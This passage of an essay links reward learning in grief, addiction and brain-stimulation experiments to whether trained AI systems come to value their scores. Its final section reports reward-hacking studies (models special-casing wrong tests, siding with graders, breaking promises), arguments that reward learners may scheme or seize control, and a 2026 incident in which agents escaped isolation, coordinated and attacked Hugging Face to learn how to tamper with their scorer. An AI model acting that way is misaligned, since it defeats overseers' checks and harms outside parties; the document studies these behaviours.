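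Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco describe a similar process, in which someone can accept that a person is dead while the sofa and the breakfast table still seem to be places where that person might appear. They doubt that brain scans taken at a single moment can reveal much about this process. Wittgenstein asked why it sounds odd to say that someone felt deep grief for a second, and they answer that grief is partly a matter of reorganising one's life, which takes time.

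In prolonged grief, this learning may stall. Bryant's university, UNSW (2026), gives the example of a bereaved person who keeps cooking for their dead partner every night. Schneck et al. (2019) trained a computer program to recognise brain activity related to a loss. Participants who showed more of this activity without being aware of it tended to have less severe grief. This would fit with the brain gradually and unconsciously adjusting to a death, but milder grief might also make such processing easier.

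In simple extinction, the friend himself loses value, whereas on the learning account the woman could stop expecting to find him and still value him as much as ever. The difference would show if the news of his death turned out to be a mistake and he walked in two years later. She should be overjoyed at once if she had only revised her expectations, but much less moved if his value had faded, at least until they had spent some rewarding time together again.

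Titi monkeys' blood oxytocin rose when researchers reunited them with their mates after about two weeks apart, but not when they met a strange female.

### Treating grief as an addiction

If prolonged grief resembles addiction, a drug for addiction might help. Gang, Kocsis and colleagues (2021) think people with prolonged grief crave the dead person partly because memories still reward them, and feel something like withdrawal in that person's absence. In *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder*, they describe a planned trial of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors and which doctors use to treat alcohol and opioid dependence. They planned to give 48 people either 50 milligrams a day or a placebo for eight weeks.

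Naltrexone would be an odd treatment for withdrawal itself, since it can cause sudden, severe withdrawal in people who use opioids. The proposal makes more sense if pleasant memories sustain the craving and the drug makes them less rewarding. But Gang and colleagues also cite evidence that naltrexone weakens people's feelings of connection to those closest to them. Critics argue in *Impairing Social Connectedness* that the treatment would demean the relationship with the dead person and isolate mourners from the people who could help them.

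The registry entry, *Naltrexone Treatment for Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)*, records that the trial ended in October 2023 with only nine participants because recruitment was too slow. A second trial, at Texas Tech University, also stopped early, with 7 of a planned 48 participants, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Naltrexone for Prolonged Grief Disorder (NPGD)*. Researchers have therefore not properly tested whether naltrexone reduces yearning.

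The evidence about the antidepressant citalopram is better. *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* describes a large placebo-controlled trial in which citalopram did not improve the symptoms of prolonged grief, although it may have relieved accompanying depression when patients also had therapy. This suggests that yearning for someone is different from being depressed, but it doesn't suggest that yearning is an addiction.

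Even if naltrexone had worked, the result could have meant either that people wanted the reward from their memories or that this reward had been sustaining a desire for the dead person.

### Withdrawal or a real loss

The comparison with withdrawal explains well why grief can be painful and hard to control, and why it can persist even when a person knows that nothing will satisfy it. Sadino and colleagues also found that dopamine-related genes in the voles' accumbens became more active two days after separation, which they think may reflect something like withdrawal. People also seem to crave partners who have left them. *Intense, Passionate, Romantic Love* describes brain scans of 15 people, taken an average of about two months after a rejection. Their reward regions responded to a photograph of the person who had rejected them.

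A smoker in withdrawal will usually accept a cigarette from any packet, but more social contact doesn't reverse bereaved people's loneliness, according to *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*. A defender of the withdrawal account could reply that each person provides a unique combination of rewards. If so, the bereaved crave something that only one person can provide, which makes the craving harder to distinguish from a desire for that person.

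Withdrawal also doesn't explain why people grieve on behalf of the dead. Ratcliffe and Fernandez Velasco point out that mourners may be concerned about what the dead person has lost, as well as about their own changed lives. The woman might be sad that her friend never met his granddaughter, even though the woman herself would have gained very little from that meeting. This suggests that her grief is partly a response to what he lost. The brain mechanisms of craving could still be why it is so painful.

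Most bereaved people adapt. About one in 20 develop prolonged grief according to Neuroscience News, or about 10% according to Hwang and colleagues. Adaptation could mean that value tracks reward, so attachment fades once the rewards stop. But if people want particular individuals, mourners could also adapt by changing their expectations and finding other things to live for, while still caring about the person who died. Both explanations predict that daily life will get easier, so recovery rates can't decide between them.

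It would be more useful to ask people who have recovered what they still want. A former smoker who no longer craves cigarettes has usually lost nothing she still cares about, but a widow who has happily remarried may still wish her first husband had lived, for his sake as well as her own.

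## When drugs and brain stimulation make the signal itself the goal

The woman who turned down the pill had never taken one. After a drug or an electrode has directly activated the reward signal, rats and people often work very hard to get it again. This behaviour is the best evidence that a learner who cares about external things can still be drawn away from them.

### Rats that stimulated their own brains

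In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds sent brief currents through a wire in a rat's brain as it wandered around an open space. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had last received one. He and Peter Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves and reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). The septal area lies deep in the front half of the brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* notes that an X-ray placed the first rat's electrode in or near this area, but nobody confirmed the exact spot.

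In the experiments Olds (1958) describes in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, stepping on a pedal sent a weak current into a rat's brain for at most half a second, so the rat had to let go and press again to get more. When the pedal did nothing, rats stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. When it delivered a rewarding current, they pressed at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times at the most effective sites. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate.

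Rats also learned to run through a maze to reach the pedal. This was evidence against a possibility Olds considered, that the small box had simply made them press compulsively. Their first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, took an average of more than 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave their feet increasingly painful shocks. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to get the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to get a meal.

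In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and a colleague gave rats an hour a day to press one lever for food or another for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they ate too little to survive. *Dopamine and Beyond* also reports that rats choose stimulation over food and water.

The effect depends on where the electrode is. A rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times a day whether it had one hour or all 24, so it seems to have had enough. Olds saw no such limit in rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus.

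These rats fit Leo Gao's point that a learner can wirehead without wanting the reward signal, since they learned to seek a pedal or the end of a maze. The current excited many kinds of cell, but later work connects the effect more closely to dopamine. In *Positive Reinforcement Mediated by Midbrain Dopamine Neurons*, Steinberg, Boivin and colleagues (2014) found that the reinforcing effect of stimulating dopamine neurons depends on both D1 and D2 receptors in the nucleus accumbens.

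### People with electrodes in their brains

The psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients in New Orleans from the 1950s onward. In 1963 he described two men who could stimulate several places in their own brains. One, who had narcolepsy, often pressed the button for the septal area. He said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he never reached one. His frantic pressing sometimes left him frustrated. The other, who had epilepsy, most often stimulated a site that made him feel he was about to recall a memory, which irritated him. In 1972 Heath described a third man, known as B-19, who pressed more than a thousand times in a three-hour session. He reported pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal, and protested when staff disconnected him.

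Other doctors tried septal stimulation as a treatment for pain, with mixed results. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* describes six patients a doctor named Gol treated in 1967. One man with cancer in his spine and hip felt no pain while the current was on, but the other five got only partial relief. In a later group, 12 of 19 patients had partial relief, and stronger currents made patients feel well and relaxed. Another doctor noted that septal stimulation could cause flushing, tingling and nausea.

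In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a 48-year-old woman who overused an electrode implanted in her thalamus for chronic pain. The stimulation also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She tampered with the device to make the current stronger. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

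These cases show that direct stimulation can take over a person's life, but not how often it would, because there are very few of them and all the patients were ill. Heath's patients also had reason to tell him what he hoped to hear. Parts of his work were ethically indefensible. He was trying to change B-19's homosexuality, and some of his psychiatric patients may not have been able to consent freely to brain surgery that offered them little benefit.

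The patients' words are still useful, because a rat can't explain why it presses. The man with epilepsy pressed a button that irritated him, which suggests that pressing doesn't simply measure pleasure.

### Wanting without liking

Berridge's distinction between "wanting" and "liking" offers an explanation. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes the result that first led him to it. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the accumbens and neighbouring striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward by themselves, but they still licked their lips at sugar as much as ever. They could also learn to dislike the taste. Berridge had expected the loss of dopamine to stop them enjoying sweet tastes.

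People show a similar pattern. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce people's desire for more food, cocaine or heroin without lowering their ratings of how pleasant these are. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they have become apathetic about such treats.

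Raising dopamine activity can make people want things more strongly. Without medication, Parkinson's patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Yet up to 45% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate certain dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or binge eating. Others crave L-dopa, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine, and visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. Because the disease alone doesn't produce these urges, these cases are unusually good evidence that raising dopamine activity can produce them in people.

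Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction starts from the fact that repeated drug binges can sensitise the dopamine system, making it react more strongly. In vulnerable people, this sensitisation can last for years. The reaction comes mainly in bursts, when the person sees something connected with the drug or vividly imagines taking it. In the formula from the salt experiment, sensitisation would work like a rise in κ. If a drug cue's remembered reward is 1 and nothing else follows, the cue is worth 1 when κ is 1, but about 4 when κ is 20, even though the drug feels no better.

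Consistent with this, a ten-year study of heavy drinkers found that those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

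Rats can even come to want something that hurts. Researchers used light to activate cells in the amygdala whenever a rat encountered a metal rod that gave it mild electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, the rats pursued that one and ignored the other.

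Although the stimulation was artificial, the rats came to pursue the rod, the sugar or the cocaine. Similarly, Gingrich's voles came to prefer the male who was present when a drug activated their dopamine receptors. An artificial signal can therefore make an external thing far more attractive than its benefit to the learner warrants.

Another explanation of addiction is that people take drugs to escape the misery of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people often relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and that cocaine is addictive although its withdrawal is often mild. Yet another explanation is that drug-taking becomes a habit. Habit may explain why someone lights a cigarette without noticing, but not how people find money and a dealer and negotiate a purchase in new circumstances every day. Some researchers also think addicted people have too little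 dopamine activity, because scans often show they have fewer D2 receptors. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may cause this loss, and that drug cues still provoke unusually strong reactions in many of the same people.

Wanting and liking usually go together. Most people who want a milkshake, for example, also enjoy it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the separation of wanting from liking as an exception that often involves artificial interference with dopamine.

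Even so, both kinds of hedonism have trouble explaining these findings. According to inferential hedonism, someone who stops expecting pleasure from a drug should lose interest in it unless she expects it to relieve something unpleasant. A craving can be unpleasant, so relief may explain many relapses, but it doesn't easily explain why people pressed a button they thought was worthless. A hedonist could reasonably reply that such pressing expresses an urge rather than a desire, but then pleasure doesn't explain everything people pursue. The rats' pursuit of the shock rod is harder for reinforcement hedonism to explain, because the rod had no known association with pleasure. If that pursuit counts as a desire, the reward signal seems able to sustain a desire by itself.

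### How many users become dependent

Most people who take an addictive drug don't become addicted. Robinson and Berridge report that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, while fewer than 4% of those who take prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. *Is sweetened water solution more reinforcing than cocaine* estimates that 10–15% of people who start by snorting cocaine eventually become dependent. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties.

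We can't attribute the gap between heroin and prescribed opioids to chemistry alone, because people who try heroin differ from patients in many ways, including how and why they take the drug, and because "problematic use" is not the same measure as addiction. We also can't use these figures to predict what would happen if everyone tried heroin, since the people who try it are not a random sample.

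People first take drugs for many reasons, such as fitting in, enjoying themselves or relieving distress, and hardly any of them need to have wanted the reward signal itself. A weak drive to feel good may be enough to lead someone to take the first dose, and an unexpectedly large reward can then reopen learning. The craving that keeps an addicted person returning to the drug comes later, and she may never have foreseen it.

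So even if the woman doesn't want the pill now, she could be wrong to assume that she would still feel that way after a year on it. Its effect lasts for the rest of her life, which makes it more like an electrode that never switches off than a single dose of heroin, which would probably not make her an addict.

### Rats that prefer company

Olds's rats had little else to do in their boxes, but later researchers have given rats an alternative. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* describes an experiment by Lenoir and colleagues in which 94% of rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to cocaine injected into a vein.

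Marco Venniro and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) let rats choose between a drug and company. One lever delivered heroin or methamphetamine, and another opened a door to a second rat. According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), the rats opened the door more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018) reports that the result held for both sexes, at different doses, and in rats that scored high on a test of addiction-like behaviour. Rats that lived with others made the same choice, so loneliness alone doesn't explain it.

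The researchers also measured craving by counting how often rats pressed the methamphetamine lever in half an hour. Some rats had given up the drug by choosing company, while others had lost access to it.

| Type of abstinence | Day 1 | Day 15 | Day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | 25 (females), 15 (males) | 38, 35 | 38, 32 |
| Chosen, with company | 19, 20 | 20, 21 | 27, 25 |

Craving grew in the rats that had lost access, as it does in some people. The other rats showed no significant increase, though their measured craving had risen slightly by day 45.

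Addicted rats were likely to choose the drug over company only when researchers delayed the company for long enough or punished the rats for seeking company (NIDA, 2018). A rat's addiction score didn't predict how much these changes affected it. Venniro's group later found that company also protected rats against cocaine, according to NIDA's *Hot Off the Press* (2021), but this time rats began to differ from one another when company took longer to arrive or more effort to get. Many people with addictions are in a similar position, because they can get the drug easily but not good company.

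Alcohol is a clear exception. In *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022) found that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. In a second experiment, which offered unfamiliar rats as company, the rats chose alcohol about 96% of the time. Living alone made rats work harder for company but didn't change this choice. Rats that lived in groups still preferred alcohol when it took 32 presses and company took two. Yet only about 15% of the same breed choose alcohol over saccharin, so alcohol isn't irresistible to them. Venniro's rats were a different breed, which may explain part of the conflict between the studies.

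It is also unclear what the rats that chose company wanted. Papastrat et al., in *Social odor choice buffers drug craving*, found that rats with a damaged sense of smell preferred cocaine to company, and that access to a partner's odour was enough to make other rats give up cocaine. Unlike most people who miss a friend, then, these rats may not care much whether their companion is there.

Rats will work to stimulate the neurons that become active when they meet young rats, according to *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*. The rats' version of the woman's pill would be a choice between that stimulation and a real companion. Venniro's experiments come close, but heroin and methamphetamine don't imitate company. The experiments do show that a drug powerful enough to cause addiction-like behaviour doesn't automatically displace everything else a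 rat will work for.

### Cravings that people resist

Many people with addictions sincerely want to stop. Portenoy's patient asked her family to keep the stimulator from her. She would have had no reason to ask if the signal had become her only goal, so some of her other desires had survived months of stimulation.

Giving in to a craving doesn't show that a person's other desires have gone. Robinson and Berridge describe addiction as a "motivational compulsion", which a person may resist many times before it prevails. They compare it to starvation, which makes food almost impossible to ignore. Suppose someone has three cravings a day and resists 99 out of every 100. Her chance of getting through a 30-day month without giving in is 0.99⁹⁰, about 40%. She will probably relapse within the month, even though she does what she thinks best nearly every time. This calculation treats the cravings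 as independent, but stress makes some of them much stronger, so the strong ones may well come in clusters.

Some theorists argue that addiction is a choice like any other, because users respond to prices, threats and rewards. Robinson and Berridge agree that users respond to these, but think sensitisation distorts the choice itself. On either view, the person still cares about something besides the drug.

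Regret is weaker evidence about what that something is. A smoker may want to quit for the hedonistic reason that she expects lung disease to be unpleasant. But a father ashamed of having missed his daughter's childhood seems to regret something that happened to her. Some users have no regrets. It would be hard to tell whether they had always cared mostly about feeling good or whether the drug had changed them, unless someone had asked them beforehand.

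Cravings are also harder than diet drinks to reconcile with de Font-Reaulx's idea that people can discount a manufactured signal. An addicted person may know exactly how the drug works and judge that it is bad for her, yet still crave it as strongly as before.

### Whether scrolling is similar

Sensitisation might also help explain compulsive doomscrolling, the everyday example from de Font-Reaulx. Robinson and Berridge devised their theory for drugs, but now think that some people become sensitised to gambling, food or sex without taking drugs. In brain scans, these people react unusually strongly to cues for the activity. Uncertainty may contribute. Rats are more attracted to a cue followed by food half the time than to one always followed by food, and a person opening a news feed doesn't know whether the next post will be worth reading.

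That makes it plausible that some compulsive scrolling works the same way, but the evidence concerns other activities. Most people who scroll too much are probably not addicted in this sense. Some scroll from habit, like the smoker who lights up without noticing, and would stop if someone pointed it out. Others are bored and mildly enjoy it. A feed can also contain things people care about for good reason, such as a photo of a friend's new baby, so scrolling bypasses the outside world much less than an electrode does.

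Moving the phone to another room could help tell these cases apart. A person acting from habit might reach for it, find it missing and carry on with her work. If a person goes to look for it, even though she says she hasn't enjoyed scrolling for weeks, her behavior is more like the cravings of Robinson and Berridge's patients.

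## Whether trained AI systems could come to value external things

Learning from reward doesn't by itself explain why people value external things. The explanations so far also rely on facts about human lives, such as that people have many innate rewards and grow up among others. AI systems learn from reward too, but many of these facts don't apply to them.

Most of today's leading AI systems are language models, which first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a program that tests code. A model usually stops learning after its release, although it can still use what it reads during a conversation. Some researchers expect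 future systems to learn mostly from reward and to keep learning while they work, as animals do.

### How human and AI training differ

| What the human case relies on | People | Today's language models | Future agents that keep learning from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many innate rewards | Food, warmth, curiosity, company and others | Scores that developers choose | Whatever developers write in |
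| Learning throughout life | Yes | Usually ends before release | Yes |
| A reward mechanism that is hard to edit | Yes, apart from drugs and electrodes | Ordinary software | Ordinary software |
| Other people who are hard to fool | Friends who watch for years | Graders that may see one attempt | Depends on the grader |
| Concepts of outside things before concepts of reward | Yes | Both come from the same text | Depends on what the agent learns first |

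A person's rewards come from many sources, and several weaken once a need is met. After a large meal, sleep or company becomes more attractive than food. A model may be scored on thousands of different tasks, but every high score requires a grader's approval. Thoughts of pleasing the grader could therefore be reinforced on every task, as Turner conceded about thoughts of reward in general.

Because a model stops learning when it is released, it avoids one danger of the woman's pill. If it found a way to raise its own score, it would be no keener to do so the next day, unless its developers used the record for further training. But it also can't learn from disappointment, as Dickinson did with the watermelon, or grow attached to one user over thirty years of good evenings, although it might keep notes about him.

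People can access their own reward mechanism only crudely, but an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) may be able to access the software that scores it. It is also harder for people to keep pretending to care, since someone like the woman's friend has had three decades to notice.

The order in which concepts form is harder to assess. People form concepts of external things before they form the concept of reward. A language model doesn't have this order, because its training text covers graders, reinforcement learning and addiction before it receives its first reward. But that text also covers a great deal about friendship and illness. If a reward arrived while the model was working out what would help someone, it could strengthen much richer concepts than a reward could in a baby.

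### Rewarding the right thoughts

Turner and Pope are hopeful because they think reward strengthens whatever a learner was computing when the reward arrived. In their view, developers could try to give reward when the system is acting for good reasons, and would not need to find a score that perfectly describes what they want. A system that already cared about people might then protect that concern by avoiding experiences that would change it, much as the woman refuses the pill.

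Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to build this kind of foresight into a learning program. The program forecasts how its training would go with and without each new experience, with the aim of judging possible changes to its values by its current ones.

Turner sees support for his view in an experiment he suggested and mentored, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. Ariana Azarbal and a colleague gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model had to write in a special exception to pass it.

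The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that required special exceptions, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They threw those answers away and trained the model on 146 honest ones, without the instruction that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated more often than the original. Training on the same answers with the instruction left in made the model cheat less.

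Each honest answer came with written reasoning, and about a third of this reasoning included an intention to pass the tests. Training on this reasoning apparently taught the model to think about passing tests even when nobody had asked it to, and this effect outweighed the good influence of the honest answers. That fits Turner's view well, though the model was imitating selected answers, which is simpler than learning from reward.

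One reader of the study pointed out that it supports only part of what Turner believes. If training favours a piece of written reasoning, the model will write more reasoning like it. It is less certain that training strengthens the hidden computation that originally produced an answer, because a different computation might produce the same words more easily. Several readers suggested repeating the experiment with the reasoning removed, and the researchers agreed this would be valuable.

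The effect also varied between models. The same data made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheat less. But every model tested cheated more after this training than after ordinary training on the same answers. The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reverses the procedure. The researchers collect answers that a model gives when told not to misbehave, then train the model on those answers as if its instructions had allowed misbehaviour. This kept models from learning to cheat on code and flatter users, even though the training signal mistakenly rewarded both. So the reasons that accompany a rewarded action can apparently push a model toward misbehaviour or away from it.

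Giving a model good values first may not be enough, however. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes experiments on gpt-oss-20b, a small model that anyone can download. Researchers gave some copies character training, which aims to instil particular values, and then reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed cheating. They then gave the copies problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the copies could pass only by cheating. Character training did not prevent the cheating. We would expect this from Gao's objection to Turner, and these models evidently lacked the foresight that Turner was counting on, though larger models might have more.

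### Byrnes's case for expecting ruthless learners

Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning rather than imitation of people. He thinks such systems will be ruthless unless their developers do something unusual. Almost every reward function in AI research is what Byrnes calls behaviourist, meaning that it depends only on what the system does and what happens in the world around it. In his theory, human sympathy and approval rewards are not behaviourist, because they also respond to thoughts.

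He worked through the question by writing a dialogue between his optimistic and pessimistic sides. The pessimist imagines a system that gets reward for saying what it believes. Sooner or later it says something it is only 95% sure of and gets the same reward. Then it tries something it is only 90% sure of. The reward depends on what the system says, not why it says it, so nothing keeps it sincere.

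A grader's mistakes add to the problem. Suppose a grader gives 1 to any answer it approves, including some false ones, and 0 to honest answers it rejects. Under the Rescorla–Wagner formula, the only values that predict all these rewards are 1 for the grader's approval and 0 for honesty. A person can avoid learning to crave nicotine by never trying it, but a system in training will encounter many of its grader's mistakes. This is the most convincing part of Byrnes's case. The optimist can still reply that if the mistakes are rare, honesty will keep much of its learned value for a long time.

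The optimist also imagines that someone has secretly put a device in your brain and triggers a reward whenever you look at wispy clouds, so you come to enjoy looking at them. If that person then told you about the device, you wouldn't immediately stop enjoying clouds or try to grab the controls. The pessimist responds with the example of a smoker who hears that e-cigarettes are cheaper, healthier and just as satisfying, and wants to try them. Both stories are believable, so they mostly show that people can either become attached to the thing that brings a reward or treat it as replaceable. Byrnes came to believe that behaviourist rewards lead to scheming, in which a system pretends to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control.

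Byrnes made a related argument in response to an essay on the "Era of Experience" by David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience. He argued that nobody, himself included, knows of a reward function that would stop a superintelligent learner of this kind from trying to kill the people who built it.

A reader thought the difficulty went deeper, and gave the example of an agent that gets reward when someone presses a button. A very simple agent would be happy watching videos of the button, a cleverer one would care about the real button, and an even cleverer one would try to get at the wire behind it. The reader suggested that people care about reality only because evolution did much of the learning for them.

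Byrnes replied that an agent that keeps learning would soon find that the videos bring no reward. It might also understand the wire perfectly and still leave it alone, because bypassing the button would end the thing it values. He accepted that the agent would become addicted if it ever tried the wire. He also pointed out that evolution often works through reward. For example, people have an innate fear of heights and learn from it how to stay away from cliffs.

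Byrnes therefore agrees with Turner that a learner can value something other than its reward signal, but he finds this much less reassuring than Turner does. An agent that values having its button pressed might seize the button and keep everyone else away from it, which would be just as dangerous even if the agent never thought about reward.

Byrnes nevertheless guesses that a safe reward function exists, because some very capable and ambitious people have good values. Developers could try to copy sympathy and approval rewards, but nobody yet knows how, and an AI system wouldn't grow up with a human body in human society. Byrnes thinks language models, by contrast, already act to some extent as if they had approval rewards, because they learned from human text. He takes no position on whether this will last as they become more capable.

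### Treating a means as an end

A system can also come to value the wrong external thing because it misunderstands what people want. Many AI systems learn their reward function from people's choices. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them to be healthy. In the second case, a good assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that mistook vegetables for her goal would cook more of them.

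To show how serious this mistake can be, they describe a world with three situations, called waiting, the means and the end. Each step spent waiting brings a reward of 0, each step at the means brings a reward of −1, and reaching the end brings a large reward, M. An agent that tries to stop waiting succeeds with a small probability, ε, at each step. Once it reaches the means, it can stay there or go on to the end, and from the end it always returns to waiting.

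Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them spent waiting, and earns 100 − 1, or 99. Now suppose the agent has learned a reward function that is correct except that it gives 5 for the means instead of −1.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Reward per step as the agent counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going round to the end | 99/102, or 0.97 | 105/102, or 1.03 |
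| Stays at the means | −1 | 5 |
| Keeps waiting | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets the most reward by staying at the means forever, which is the worst possible outcome for the person it serves. Even a small error in the rewards can cause this. In this example, it would be enough to give the means a reward of 1, a hundredth of the reward for the end.

The usual method of learning from choices can produce a much larger error. It is based on the assumption that people compare only the rewards they can see in each option, but people also think about what the options lead to. In the three-situation world, being at the means is nearly as good as being at the end, since the end is only one step away. If a person's choices reflect this, the method will assign a value of about 97 to the means and about 99 to the end, compared with 0 for waiting.

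Marklund and colleagues expect problems wherever an end is hard to revisit and the means to it is easy to repeat. In a 2018 study, a program learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge using a reward function learned from human feedback. The program had to get past a ladder to reach a key, but the function also rewarded climbing, and the program stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist might begin by asking a patient to resist washing his hands for one minute. If it were rewarded for each success, it might keep asking for one more minute and never cure him, because he would leave once cured.

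The proof covers only the three-situation world, and it assumes an agent that finds the best possible plan for its reward function. Turner doubts that training produces such agents, although the Atari program got stuck even though it was far from perfect. People also turn means into ends, as Allport described, but they may be less likely to get stuck because many of their rewards weaken with repetition. In this example, by contrast, the millionth step at the means brings as much reward as the first.

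### Whether models pursue their scores

When a language model cheats on a graded task, it may be pursuing a high score. It may also be cheating from habit, because training has strengthened the cheating itself, or it may have wrongly concluded that the user only cared about passing the tests. Measuring how often models cheat isn't enough to determine which of these is true.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using a method similar to the devaluation tests on rats. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader, then checked whether its behaviour changed. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

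The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other implied the opposite. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Difference |
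|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version usually sided with the grader against OpenAI's leaders, whether the grader or the leaders favoured honesty. Its behaviour depended so much on what it believed about the grader that a fixed habit of breaking promises can't explain it. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly wrote code in the style they thought the grader preferred, such as using double quotes, while the influence of users relative to OpenAI's leaders changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more eager to please everyone.

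The model may have taken the grader's preferences as the best guide to what the task required. This is harder to rule out, though some of the model's written reasoning counts against it. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but attached information showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the user's request. The researchers picked this example because it was striking, but in their tests for this behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30–32% of attempts.

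Training gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which training on reward hacking increased misbehaviour in situations unlike those in training.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue its grader's approval, but they don't show that the model wants approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use a definition that also covers models seeking approval for another reason, such as to stop developers from modifying them.

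An incident in July 2026 showed how far AI agents may go when they expect to fail. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks, some of which were impossible. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

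The agents seemed to attack mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not included such a check, so submitting the answers would have earned them full marks. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Difficulty also mattered, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

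Habit doesn't explain this well, because the agents worked together for days and tried new approaches when old ones failed, much like the mathematician with his conjecture. They hadn't simply misread the task either, since many recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond it. But the task may still have contributed. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* considered the benchmark, ExploitGym, a significant cause, noting that models in ExploitGym are told to hack and that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken in the intended way. Another reader pointed out that the published version of ExploitGym penalises answers obtained by the wrong route, so the agents' fear was reasonable.

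A desire for high scores of their own doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and their reasoning showed a general inclination to help their peers. They often risked less than this suggests, because recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and told some of them that they had no score left to lose. Even so, these agents apparently weren't working only for their own scores. At least one other agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

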